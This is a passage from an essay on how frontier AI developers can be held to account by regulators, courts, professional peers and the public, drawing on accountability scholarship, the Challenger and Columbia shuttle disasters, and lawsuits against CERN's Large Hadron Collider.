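# To whom frontier AI developers answer: regulators, courts, legislatures, professional peers and the public

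## What an accountability forum is, and the main kinds

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide which dangers to test a model for, how much danger to accept and when to release the model, and these decisions affect people who have never dealt with them. The people to whom a company must explain its decisions are often not the people who can act on the explanation. A journalist can ask about nearly anything but can't force the company to answer or to change what it does. A judge can order a company to pay or to stop, but only on a claim that somebody has brought.

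Scholars of public administration have studied such questions for decades under the name of accountability, mostly with ministries and agencies in mind. The word comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed. The obligation has since reversed, and rulers now owe an account to the people they rule.

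### An account, a forum and a consequence

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify what it did, and a forum, which can question the actor and reach a verdict. The actor may then face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens keeps the definition narrow because the word has come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" in everyday political talk. People use it for openness, fairness, efficiency and decent behaviour in general, which makes it hard to say whether a given organisation is accountable.

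Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements, and a relationship needs all of them to qualify:

1. There is an actor and there is a forum. A company and a particular regulator will do; a company and the world at large will not.
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. It may be a legal duty or an informal one, and an actor can even impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit.
3. The actor explains and justifies. Propaganda does not count, and neither does general information for the public.
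4. The subject is the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

The relationship has three stages, which Bovens calls informing, debating and judging. First, the actor reports what it did and how it turned out, with reasons if something went wrong. Then the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum approves or condemns the conduct. The debating stage is the easiest to skip. If a company files a report with an agency that never responds, the process ends at informing.

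Transparency falls short of this because publishing information does not put it before anyone in particular who will scrutinise it. Bovens does not dismiss openness, since a forum can do little without information, but a company can publish a long document without having to answer questions about it. For example, a frontier developer is being transparent when it posts its safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework becomes part of an account once an identifiable body can ask why the company ran one test and skipped another, and can impose consequences depending on the answer.

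Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the seventh element, the possibility of consequences for the actor. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only sharing information, without commitment. In his view, a forum that has never punished anyone can still hold an actor to account, provided that it has the power to punish.

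Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward what they find, and because some have no formal power to punish. In many countries this is true of ombudsmen, the officials who investigate citizens' complaints, yet they can be very effective at securing redress. Consequences in Bovens's sense include fines, criminal penalties, a veto over the actor's decision, and even the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, lost her public standing and her career because of the publicity. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, which leads parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the head of the agency.

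If embarrassment counts as a consequence, any critic with a large enough audience starts to look like a forum. The other elements of the definition therefore have to exclude critics who aren't forums, above all the obligation to come forward. A company that feels free to ignore a critic is not accountable to that critic, even if the criticism is good.

Accountability in this sense also looks backward, but a forum doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe to act. The conduct it examines includes decisions about risk, such as whether to test a model or tighten its safeguards. A company makes these decisions long before any harm, and a forum can demand that it justify them the following week. Bovens adds that actors anticipate verdicts and adjust their conduct in advance, and that some parliaments make ministers justify their positions before a European meeting as well as after it.

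### Two ways of sorting the forums

Twenty years before Bovens, Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, sorted accountability into four types in a study of the Challenger space shuttle accident. Each type is a way for a public agency to manage the different expectations that many people have of it. Roberts (2002), in *Keeping Public Officials Accountable through Dialogue*, explains that the types differ in whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation and whether the degree of control is high or low.

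| Source of control | High degree of control | Low degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the organisation | **Bureaucratic**: superiors supervise and give directions | **Professional**: managers defer to the expertise of peers or staff |
| Outside the organisation | **Legal**: an outside party enforces a law or a contract | **Political**: the agency responds to elected officials, clients and other agencies |

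"Degree of control" here means how closely somebody else determines what the agency does. Imperial's *Accountability*, a set of university lecture notes, matches each cell to a familiar relationship. Bureaucratic accountability is that of a subordinate to a superior, with close supervision and standard procedures. Legal accountability is that of an agent to a principal who can impose formal sanctions. Professional accountability is that of an expert to a layperson, where experts accept that they must answer for results but insist on latitude in how they get them. Political accountability is that of a representative to constituents. Lindberg's *Mapping accountability* (2013) later added a third dimension, the direction of the relationship, to the source and strength of control.

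Bovens sorts by a simpler question, which is who receives the account. He finds at least five kinds of forum:

- Political forums are elected representatives, parties and voters, with the media as an informal addition. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and the account travels back up the same chain.
- Legal forums are courts. Bovens thinks legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because the court applies detailed standards that already exist.
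- Administrative forums are auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities, which carry out regular scrutiny from outside.
- Professional forums are associations and disciplinary tribunals that enforce a code on their members.
- Social forums are interest groups, charities, clients and the public at large.

Bovens has doubts about social forums, which often cannot judge or sanction and are not always easy to identify. An agency usually explains itself to them because it feels it ought to. He calls this horizontal accountability, as opposed to vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor. Most administrative forums fall in between. They have few powers of their own to enforce compliance but report to a minister or parliament that can, an arrangement Bovens calls diagonal accountability.

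Neither scheme fits an AI company without changes, because all three scholars were writing about public bodies. The bureaucratic type fits worst. Romzek and Dubnick locate it inside the agency, in the chain of command. A private developer has a chain of command too, but the supervisor that interests everybody else is a regulator, which is outside the company. Read strictly, the grid would put the regulator in the legal cell with the courts, as an outside party with a high degree of control. But a regulator with continuing powers can come back every month, ask for documents when nobody has sued and order changes, whereas a court waits for a case and then decides it.

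A second, deeper mismatch is that Bovens's political chain starts with voters who delegate power, and no voter delegated anything to an AI company. Mulgan (2001), in *The accountability of Community Sector Agencies*, compared government departments, listed companies and charities in Australia, and found that a company answers to different parties for different things. It answers to courts and regulators, on behalf of the public, for legal compliance and honest accounts, and primarily to its owners for its general direction and performance. Customers can complain about what they bought, but normally have no right to question the company's policy. Mulgan observes that occasional proposals to make companies also answer to wider "stakeholders" typically include no duty to release information or accept directions.

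Under that default, whether to release a dangerous model is a question of general direction, so shareholders decide it unless a law provides otherwise. Mulgan also explains why societies have tolerated this. Profit is a fairly clear measure of success, and the clearer a company's goal, the less need there is to supervise how it pursues that goal. This reasoning works well enough for a furniture maker, but it works badly when the possible harm falls on outsiders and doesn't show up in the accounts until it happens. Until then, there is nothing to examine except the company's tests, its safeguards and its decision to go ahead.

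The table below gives the terms as they apply to developers from here on, next to their nearest relatives in the two schemes.

| Kind of accountability | To whom the developer answers | Romzek and Dubnick | Bovens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | A supervisor who can inspect and direct; chiefly a regulator with continuing powers | Bureaucratic, but inside the agency | Administrative |
| Legal | A court, or an enforcer who can go to court, over breach of a legal duty | Legal | Legal |
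| Professional | People with the same expertise, by the standards of their field | Professional, but inside the agency | Professional |
| Political | Elected representatives and, through them, voters | Political | Political |
| Social | The public, civil-society groups or the press, directly | Partly covered by political | Social, with the media under political |

The same public agency can appear in two rows. It acts as a bureaucratic forum when it inspects a developer and orders changes. If it has to persuade a judge that the developer broke the law, the accountability is legal and the judge decides. The professional row applies less well to machine-learning researchers because they aren't licensed. Bovens has in mind bodies like the medical tribunal, whose standards bind every member and which can take away a doctor's licence.

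### Many eyes and many hands

An organisation that answers to several forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information and judges by different criteria, so the same conduct can satisfy one and outrage another. Romzek (2015), in *Living Accountability*, recalls a city administrator who received an award from a professional association at lunch and lost the job at the city commission's meeting that evening. Adding forums does not necessarily increase accountability, because an actor may spend its effort on the most vocal forum or play one off against another.

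The problem of many hands is the same difficulty from the forum's side. Many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation, some of them have left by the time it goes wrong, and an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond in four ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts and regulators often do because it spares them the search for a culprit. It can call the person at the top to account, or hold any member answerable for the whole. Or it can work out what each individual did. Medical tribunals attempt this, and Bovens considers it the fairest course morally.

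### The three stages applied to AI

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the three stages from this literature and asks how well they work for AI. A forum must be able to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. In Kun's account, the process begins when someone delegates a task to an AI system. A forum asks for an explanation, the developer or operator responds, and the two sides debate. The forum then judges and, if necessary, imposes a sanction, after which someone updates the system. If the forum's information is incomplete, it can ask again. A forum could be, for example, a manager who reviews developers' work, a regulator that audits a company, or a stakeholder group that starts an audit and publicises what it finds.

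Kun insists, as Bovens does, that there is no accountability without a sanction. A sanction may punish either what the forum found or a refusal to answer. Kun notes that Lindberg would count only the second kind as part of accountability proper. The difference matters in practice because a forum that can fine a company for withholding a document may still have no power to act on what the document reveals.

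Kun finds debate missing more often than any other stage, and even his example of AI accountability done well lacks it. In 2020 a team of outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for employers. They checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, a group counts as harmed if it is hired at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The company helped the auditors with its code, and they agreed to give it 30 days to fix any problem before they published. The company passed, but the auditors reached their judgement without it present, and the only sanction available was publishing the results. The audit can still count as accountability under Bovens's definition, which allows voluntary audits and informal consequences. However, it was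 a mild form and depended on the company's willingness to give outsiders access.

Kun's example of failure is the Houston school district, which used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and based dismissals and pay rises on the ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated them. The teachers won in court, which was a forum with real power but a slow one, and the district stopped using the algorithm roughly a decade after it had begun.

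Some writers on technology would rely on customers to hold developers accountable. The developer would release a product, listen to complaints and improve it. Kun compares this approach to a king who tells his barons to trust him and, if they think he plunders too much, to move out of England. Customers can leave, but they rarely know enough to judge the system, and the harm may come faster than they can react. In 2025 Kun concluded that neither market pressure nor law was strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. He also repeats a warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

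Kun's chain ends with an update because he thinks the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct. Bovens treats that as one of three purposes. Accountability can help an organisation learn, give elected bodies control, and stop power from concentrating and being abused. An arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly. Very strict oversight, for instance, may curb abuse but make an agency so preoccupied with its rules that it learns nothing.

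### Who may judge a risk

When people ask who should judge an AI company, they tend to confuse legal standing, authority to judge and expertise, though a person or body can have one without the others. Legal standing is a complainant's right to bring a particular claim before a court. Authority to judge is a forum's recognised right to decide a question for others. Mulgan makes something like this authority part of accountability itself, in that whoever calls for an account asserts a right to demand answers and, where appropriate, to impose sanctions. Expertise is knowledge of the subject, and it confers neither standing nor authority.

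Suppose an AI system helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital may well have standing to sue the developer, though nobody on its staff understands the model. A security researcher at a university could perhaps explain the attack line by line but would have no standing. The judge has authority to decide the case but may never have written a program. To work, an accountability arrangement has to combine standing, expertise and authority, usually by having experts testify before the forum that decides.

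The division matters most for catastrophic-risk claims, meaning statements about how likely a technology is to cause mass death or comparable harm, or about whether safeguards prevent it. Such a claim often combines a factual question about how likely the harm is with a question of values about how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and to whom. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance that its new model will help someone start a pandemic. Two officials may both accept that estimate, but one may find the risk tolerable given the medicines the model could help discover while the other finds it outrageous. Further tests of the model won't settle their disagreement. Better tests could help if two other officials agree to allow a risk of at most one in 100,000 but disagree about whether the model meets that limit.

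Expertise helps establish how safe a model is, but the views of experts and the company carry no special weight on how safe it must be before release. This is a reason to want a forum with authority as well as one with knowledge. It is also a reason to distrust phrases like "safe enough to release", which combine a measurement with a preference. The two questions are not perfectly separable. When the evidence is thin, somebody has to choose whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the critics must show that it is dangerous, and that choice is itself about values, though it usually looks like a technical detail.

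An organisation can also settle the second part without doing the first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, reports that foam debris had struck the shuttle on every mission. NASA repeatedly classed the problem as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis.

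## The Challenger accident: when an agency answered to the wrong forum

Romzek and Dubnick drew up their four types of accountability to explain the loss of NASA's space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed, and engineers had warned about that seal the night before. Romzek and Dubnick argued that NASA had worked so hard to answer to politicians and its own hierarchy that it neglected the standards of its experts.

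### The seal and the night before the launch

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in Utah and shipped by rail in segments. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. At each joint between segments, two thin rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, had to hold back the hot gas. Thiokol had expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but in a 1977 test it bent the joint open. The backup ring could therefore fail to seal the joint just when it was needed.

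Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called the design unacceptable and said it went against industry and government practice for such rings. The Rogers Commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, found no reply to Miller's memos (*Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986). Hot gas first damaged a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. As more damage appeared, Thiokol and NASA raised the amount they considered acceptable.

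NASA's own leak tests caused some of the O-ring trouble. Technicians checked the seals by blowing compressed air between the rings, which left holes in the protective putty, and gas could later reach the rubber through those holes. A low-pressure test could miss a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure. The share of flights with O-ring trouble at the rocket's nozzle joint then rose from 12% to 56%, and to 88% after another pressure increase.

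Cold made the rings less reliable as seals. After a launch in January 1985 with the rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far, engineers found soot beyond the first ring. Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. That July, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches because a ring in a nozzle joint had failed to seal. Lawrence Mulloy, the Marshall manager in charge of the boosters, waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's.

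On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning would be below freezing. That evening, in a telephone conference, their vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, gave NASA their advice not to launch with the rings colder than 53°F. According to testimony before the Rogers Commission, a senior Marshall official said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

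Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call to confer privately and took thirty. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cost lives, and a colleague argued their case again with sketches and photographs, until both saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided in favour of launching, and the company told NASA that it had changed its mind. The officials at the top of the shuttle programme gave final approval without hearing about the argument, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F.

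Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles switched that evening without his noticing, and Thiokol tried to prove that the motor would fail. Nobody at the company had openly decided to shift the burden of proof. Thiokol couldn't prove it, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

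### How legitimate demands crowded out the experts

The commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. On this reading, the accident was mainly a failure of communication and management. Romzek and Dubnick thought this explanation was too narrow because it left out the outside demands that had shaped NASA.

Their argument starts with the NASA of the 1960s, which relied on professional accountability. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, gives the history, citing them for part of it. During the Apollo programme, NASA did most of its work in-house, and its top administrators stayed in close touch with the technology. Then the Vietnam War drained the federal budget and support for spaceflight weakened. To win approval for the shuttle from a reluctant Congress,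 NASA promised that it would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites on many flights a year. Congress approved it on that basis, and this political commitment made NASA answerable for cost and schedule.

NASA became more bureaucratic as it handed more work to contractors, because it needed a huge set of rules to coordinate them. Engineers who had built things now supervised contractors and filled in forms. Budget pressure had also affected the choice of booster. Thiokol ranked last of four bidders on design and development, but NASA's selection officials judged that its lower cost outweighed the technical criticisms.

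Romzek and Dubnick's argument is uncomfortable because they accept that the demands on NASA were legitimate. Congress is entitled to ask what a spacecraft costs, and an agency that spends public money needs procedures. They claim that meeting these demands distracted NASA from the professional standards that had been its strength. An agency can therefore become more dangerous while becoming more accountable, in that it answers to more people about more things. They also warned that the reforms under way after the accident were moving NASA still further from professional accountability and were as likely to worsen its problems as to solve them.

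What happened at Thiokol fits this account very well. When Lund switched from an engineer's role to a manager's, he stopped answering to colleagues who could judge the evidence and started answering to superiors and a customer who wanted to fly. But safety also failed in the 1960s, when professional accountability was supposedly strong. A fire during a ground test in 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1.

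### When the experts themselves accept the damage

Vaughan had been looking for an organisation that broke its own rules, and NASA seemed to be one. But in the archives she "found something completely different", she told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, 2025). Over nearly a decade, engineers and managers together had come to treat a clear departure from the design as normal, so the managers were not knowingly gambling with lives. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

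Each time a booster came back damaged, the team responsible for it treated the damage as a heightened risk. They analysed it, found and fixed a local cause, and concluded from tests and calculations that the problem was within acceptable limits. Most flights came back without damage, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When damage recurred, the team compared it with what they had already accepted. Each step was small, and the team could defend it with numbers.

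People outside the team would have struggled to object. NASA held aggressive reviews before each launch, whose participants were there to find flaws. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the team's own engineering, so they could challenge only what the team showed them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because it results from how large organisations divide their work, without anyone having to hide anything.

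Vaughan agrees with Romzek and Dubnick that political and bureaucratic accountability grew stronger at NASA. But she finds that they joined the old technical culture without replacing it, and that all three contributed to the accident. Concern about the schedule discouraged the team from stopping flights for more tests, and following every rule reassured them that their conclusions were sound. Engineers in the technical culture were expected to make rigorous, quantitative arguments, but Boisjoly's argument on the eve of the launch, though strong, was qualitative. Marshall's managers found errors in Thiokol's hastily prepared charts and criticised them, as good engineers would. In Vaughan's account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage to the seals but no catastrophe.

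The engineers also had the evidence they needed, but they did not chart temperature against seal damage across all the launches. Two investigators, neither of them an engineer, did so after the accident and found a conclusive relationship. Deferring to the engineers that night would have saved Challenger, but the shuttle was still flying because decision-makers had accepted their earlier analyses.

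*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, supports Vaughan on one point. It reports that senior engineers and managers there had studied the joints and sincerely concluded that they were safe, largely because full test firings had gone well. Ray, who had objected since 1977, told investigators that he could pick up the phone and talk to anybody. He was free to dissent but lost the argument. The same history also has evidence for Romzek and Dubnick. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project, thought that Marshall had run too few tests, and made them too mild, to save money. Tight budgets can mislead experts, even when nobody overrules them, by leaving them less evidence to judge by.

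Vaughan's account has its own difficulties. The philosopher Robert Allinson complains, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, that it reduces the launch decision to administrators going through their routines. Ray's memos and Boisjoly's warnings also show that normalization was never complete, although Vaughan allows for disputes within a shared culture. She seems right that no one set out to do wrong. It is much less clear that NASA's managers broke no rules, as she says, because the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not reported the launch constraint to the next level up, which NASA's procedures required it to do.

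### Columbia, seventeen years later

Both explanations imply that replacing a few managers would not be enough, and in 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. During launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). Sixteen days later, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

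Engineers had seen the impact on film and asked for military satellite images of the wing, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how to do so, and apologised to the Defense Department because an earlier request had not gone through the proper channels. To get the pictures, the engineers had to prove that the foam was dangerous, which only the pictures could have helped them do. The board concluded that loyalty to hierarchy and procedure, which it called "bureaucratic accountability", had replaced deference to technical expertise. Romzek and Dubnick had said nearly the same thing in 1987.

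The years before the flight seem closer to Vaughan's account. NASA's engineers had decided early on that the shuttle could tolerate foam strikes, and they treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. They classed foam strikes as "in-family" problems, meaning those within past experience. The board found no record of growing alarm like the one the booster engineers left before Challenger. No manager had to suppress the engineers' judgement in those years, because the engineers themselves had misjudged the risk. To assess the damage during the flight, the contractor Boeing applied a computer model to an impact 400 times outside the limits for which it had been validated, and NASA's own staff did not know the model well enough to object.

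The board's agreement with Vaughan doesn't independently confirm her theory, because she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report. But the refused request for images and the untested assumptions about foam don't depend on her theory.

Romzek and Dubnick were partly right to warn that the reforms after Challenger would do harm, but many of the reforms also lapsed. President Reagan took most commercial cargo off the shuttle, which relieved some of the pressure to fly, and Congress paid for repairs and a new orbiter. The historian Alex Roland told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that NASA had responded "in just the right way" but that its resolve then eroded. The board likewise found that managers undid many of the changes over time, under pressure from the government to cut costs. In partial support of Romzek and Dubnick's warning, the board also found that NASA had made so many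 changes after Challenger that people believed the system was safe, and that the layers of panels and procedures that had bred false confidence before the accident had returned in full.

Romzek and Dubnick better explain where the pressure came from and why managers overruled worried engineers when it mattered most, while Vaughan better explains why so few engineers were worried. A reform that only restored deference to experts would have helped on the night before Challenger's launch, but it would have done little in the nine years before it.

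### From a space agency to an AI developer

The normalization of deviance applies most easily to AI. A developer that releases a model with a known weakness and sees no disaster will be tempted to treat this as evidence of safety and accept a slightly larger weakness next time. Such evidence is weak when disasters are rare. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if every flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a better than one in three chance that the first 24 all succeeded. Structural secrecy also applies to AI, because outside evaluators can usually examine only what a company lets them see.

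NASA and frontier AI developers face different pressures. NASA had no shareholders, and its schedule came from promises to Congress, a forum entitled to an explanation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could therefore tell Congress and the White House to take responsibility for their part. A developer that hurries because a competitor is about to release a better model is not answering to any forum, since the competitor has no right to an explanation and no duty to the public. However, a race doesn't have to silence experts. NASA was racing the Soviet Union in the 1960s, when Romzek and Dubnick think it deferred to its experts, though it also had far more money then.

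Thiokol is in some ways a closer comparison to AI developers than NASA is. It was a private company with competitors, and its managers were the ones who reversed the recommendation against launching. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned that if Thiokol did not fix the seals soon, it might lose the contract to a rival or there might be a failure in flight. At that point, competition was a reason to make the rocket safer. Six months later the customer wanted to launch, and Thiokol's wish to please it worked against safety.

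Access to documents is another difference between NASA and a private AI developer. Vaughan could draw on more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents that the presidential commission had collected and the National Archives kept. A private developer's test results and internal messages do not go into a public archive unless somebody with legal power demands them, so after an AI accident, outsiders might never learn whether the company's experts had objected.

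Professional accountability also depends on a profession with standards of its own. The shuttle's engineers had one, but it gave them less protection than one might expect. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly quotes a rule of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that members must tell an employer what harm to expect if it overrules their judgement. He had done that, but the rule did not make his employer listen. He writes that the engineers who objected to the launch were punished to varying degrees for testifying about it. He sued Thiokol for a billion dollars and NASA for ten million, and complained in another essay, *Accountability*, that there had been "zero accountability to date". Licensing would not have changed much, because most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers.

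AI research has even less professional regulation, with no licences and no tribunal that can ban a researcher from the work. The closest thing it has to a professional code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists. Under the 2018 version, people should take extraordinary care with machine learning, and should either frequently reassess a system whose risks they cannot reliably predict or not deploy it. This standard is demanding, but the association can at most expel a member, and an AI company can hire people who never joined.

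Ray and Miller could also point to established practice for O-rings, and Ray took the problem to two seal manufacturers, who shared his doubts. AI researchers have no comparably settled rules for how much testing shows that a model is safe, so a dissenter has less to appeal to. It is also harder to say who should defer to whom, because the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, are themselves scientists and, like Lund, have to act as both technical experts and managers.

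AI research therefore has many experts but is not yet a profession in the sense that Romzek and Dubnick's argument requires. Licences and a disciplinary body would give researchers grounds for resisting an employer. These measures would do less about the problem Vaughan found, because a tribunal of peers who had all grown used to the same flaw would probably see nothing to punish.

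## Courts asked to stop a particle collider, and how far judges defer on risk

Judges are outsiders to the professions they examine, so they have had less chance to grow used to a flaw, and they can order people to stop. In 2008 several people asked courts to stop CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from starting the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes subatomic particles together in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. They feared that it would destroy the Earth. Like many claims about catastrophic risk from AI, theirs concerned an unprecedented event, and no safe test could settle it.

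### Cases that ended before the physics

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop CERN's particle collider. They argued that its collisions might create a strangelet, a speck of unusual matter that turns everything it touches into more of itself. They also argued that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or a particle called a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction. Because CERN belongs to European governments, they mainly targeted two US agencies that had helped pay for the collider, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. They claimed that the agencies had not complied with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an agency to study the environmental effects before it takes a "major Federal action".

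The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* in September 2008 without considering whether the collider was dangerous, although the government had submitted CERN's safety report and three physicists had filed a brief. Judge Helen Gillmor asked instead whether the American share of the project was large enough to count as a major federal action. The US had paid $531 million, or 9%, of the construction cost of about $5.84 billion, and an earlier court had found 10% too little. The US could also attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Gillmor therefore concluded that she had no jurisdiction.

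Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that the political process was the right place for disagreements about policy. The plaintiffs had little recourse there, because although Congress could have withheld further money, no American official had a vote on whether the collider ran.

The Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal in August 2010, when the collider was already running, on the different ground that he lacked standing (*Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*, 2010). He had to show an injury, a link between that injury and the US government's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would help. An injury requires a "credible threat of harm", and Wagner had alleged only that the experiments might have bad consequences. CERN alone controlled the collider, so the lack of an American study could not cause the Earth's destruction.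 Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling would not have bound it.

The three judges discussed no scientific evidence, although "credible threat" sounds like a judgment on the physics. Physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had offered the judges some help through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009). They complained that the plaintiffs had presented the physicists' earlier brief as if it supported the lawsuit.

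The rule on standing makes it hardest to get into court over a catastrophic risk while a judge could still prevent the disaster, because a future disaster is always somewhat speculative. Someone who sues after an attack, as California did in its case against OpenAI, can at least point to something that happened.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed a suit against CERN because a treaty gives the laboratory immunity in Switzerland. In a case against Austria, one of CERN's member states, opponents of the collider asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order to halt it. The court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether its judges considered the risk.

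A German woman tried to make her government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. After losing in the administrative courts, she went to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), which held her complaint inadmissible in February 2010 because she had not substantiated it. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account" of how the collider would cause a disaster. They added that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

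Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, she had to argue that there was a danger, while the other side did not have to prove safety. But the judges asked much less of her than NASA's managers had asked of the engineers. The judges wanted a coherent account of the danger, not proof. Without some such threshold, anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a disaster.

A court in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia later came closest to deciding whether the collider was dangerous. In *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, Live Science quotes the state's justice ministry as saying the court found that, in view of CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, the state of science ruled out a hazard. The court therefore considered the risk but relied on reports from CERN, which operates the collider.

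### The safety report and its authors

CERN's management had commissioned the 2008 report from five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their case mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than the collider can produce. They estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision had struck the Earth since it formed. The collider would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two major detectors over the planned life of the experiments. The Earth had therefore already survived the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times, and the Sun about a billion times.

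The group acknowledged a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough to remain in the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues closed the gap in three steps. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists broadly accept but nobody has directly observed. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made. For black holes that are both stable and neutral, the group relied on calculations by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. According to these, such a black hole would need billions of years to do harm under some theories, and under the others, black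 holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain very dense stars, including white dwarfs, that astronomers can still see.

Four of the report's five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and Johnson notes that the first version listed a CERN affiliation for the fifth too. Mangano was in the group that relied on his calculations. Giddings was not at CERN when he did the work, but CERN had already granted him a visiting post, which he held in 2009. Johnson compares this to a drug company bringing a product to market based on its own employees' assurances.

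The conclusions also grew firmer as they moved up through CERN, though the calculations stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The assessment group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the work proof and said it excluded any possibility of danger. Qualifications were lost on the way up, much as doubts were at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

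None of this shows that the physicists were wrong. Johnson also overstates his case when he writes that CERN had abandoned the evaporation argument by 2008. Ellis and colleagues still used it, with the dense stars as a further safeguard. An episode at an earlier collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, better supports the objection to insiders. Four physicists, three of whom were planning experiments on the machine, calculated that under one set of assumptions the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000. They described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised the paper, they revised the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable. Their expertise qualified them to estimate the risk but gave them no authority to accept it on everyone else's behalf.

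### When the argument itself may be wrong

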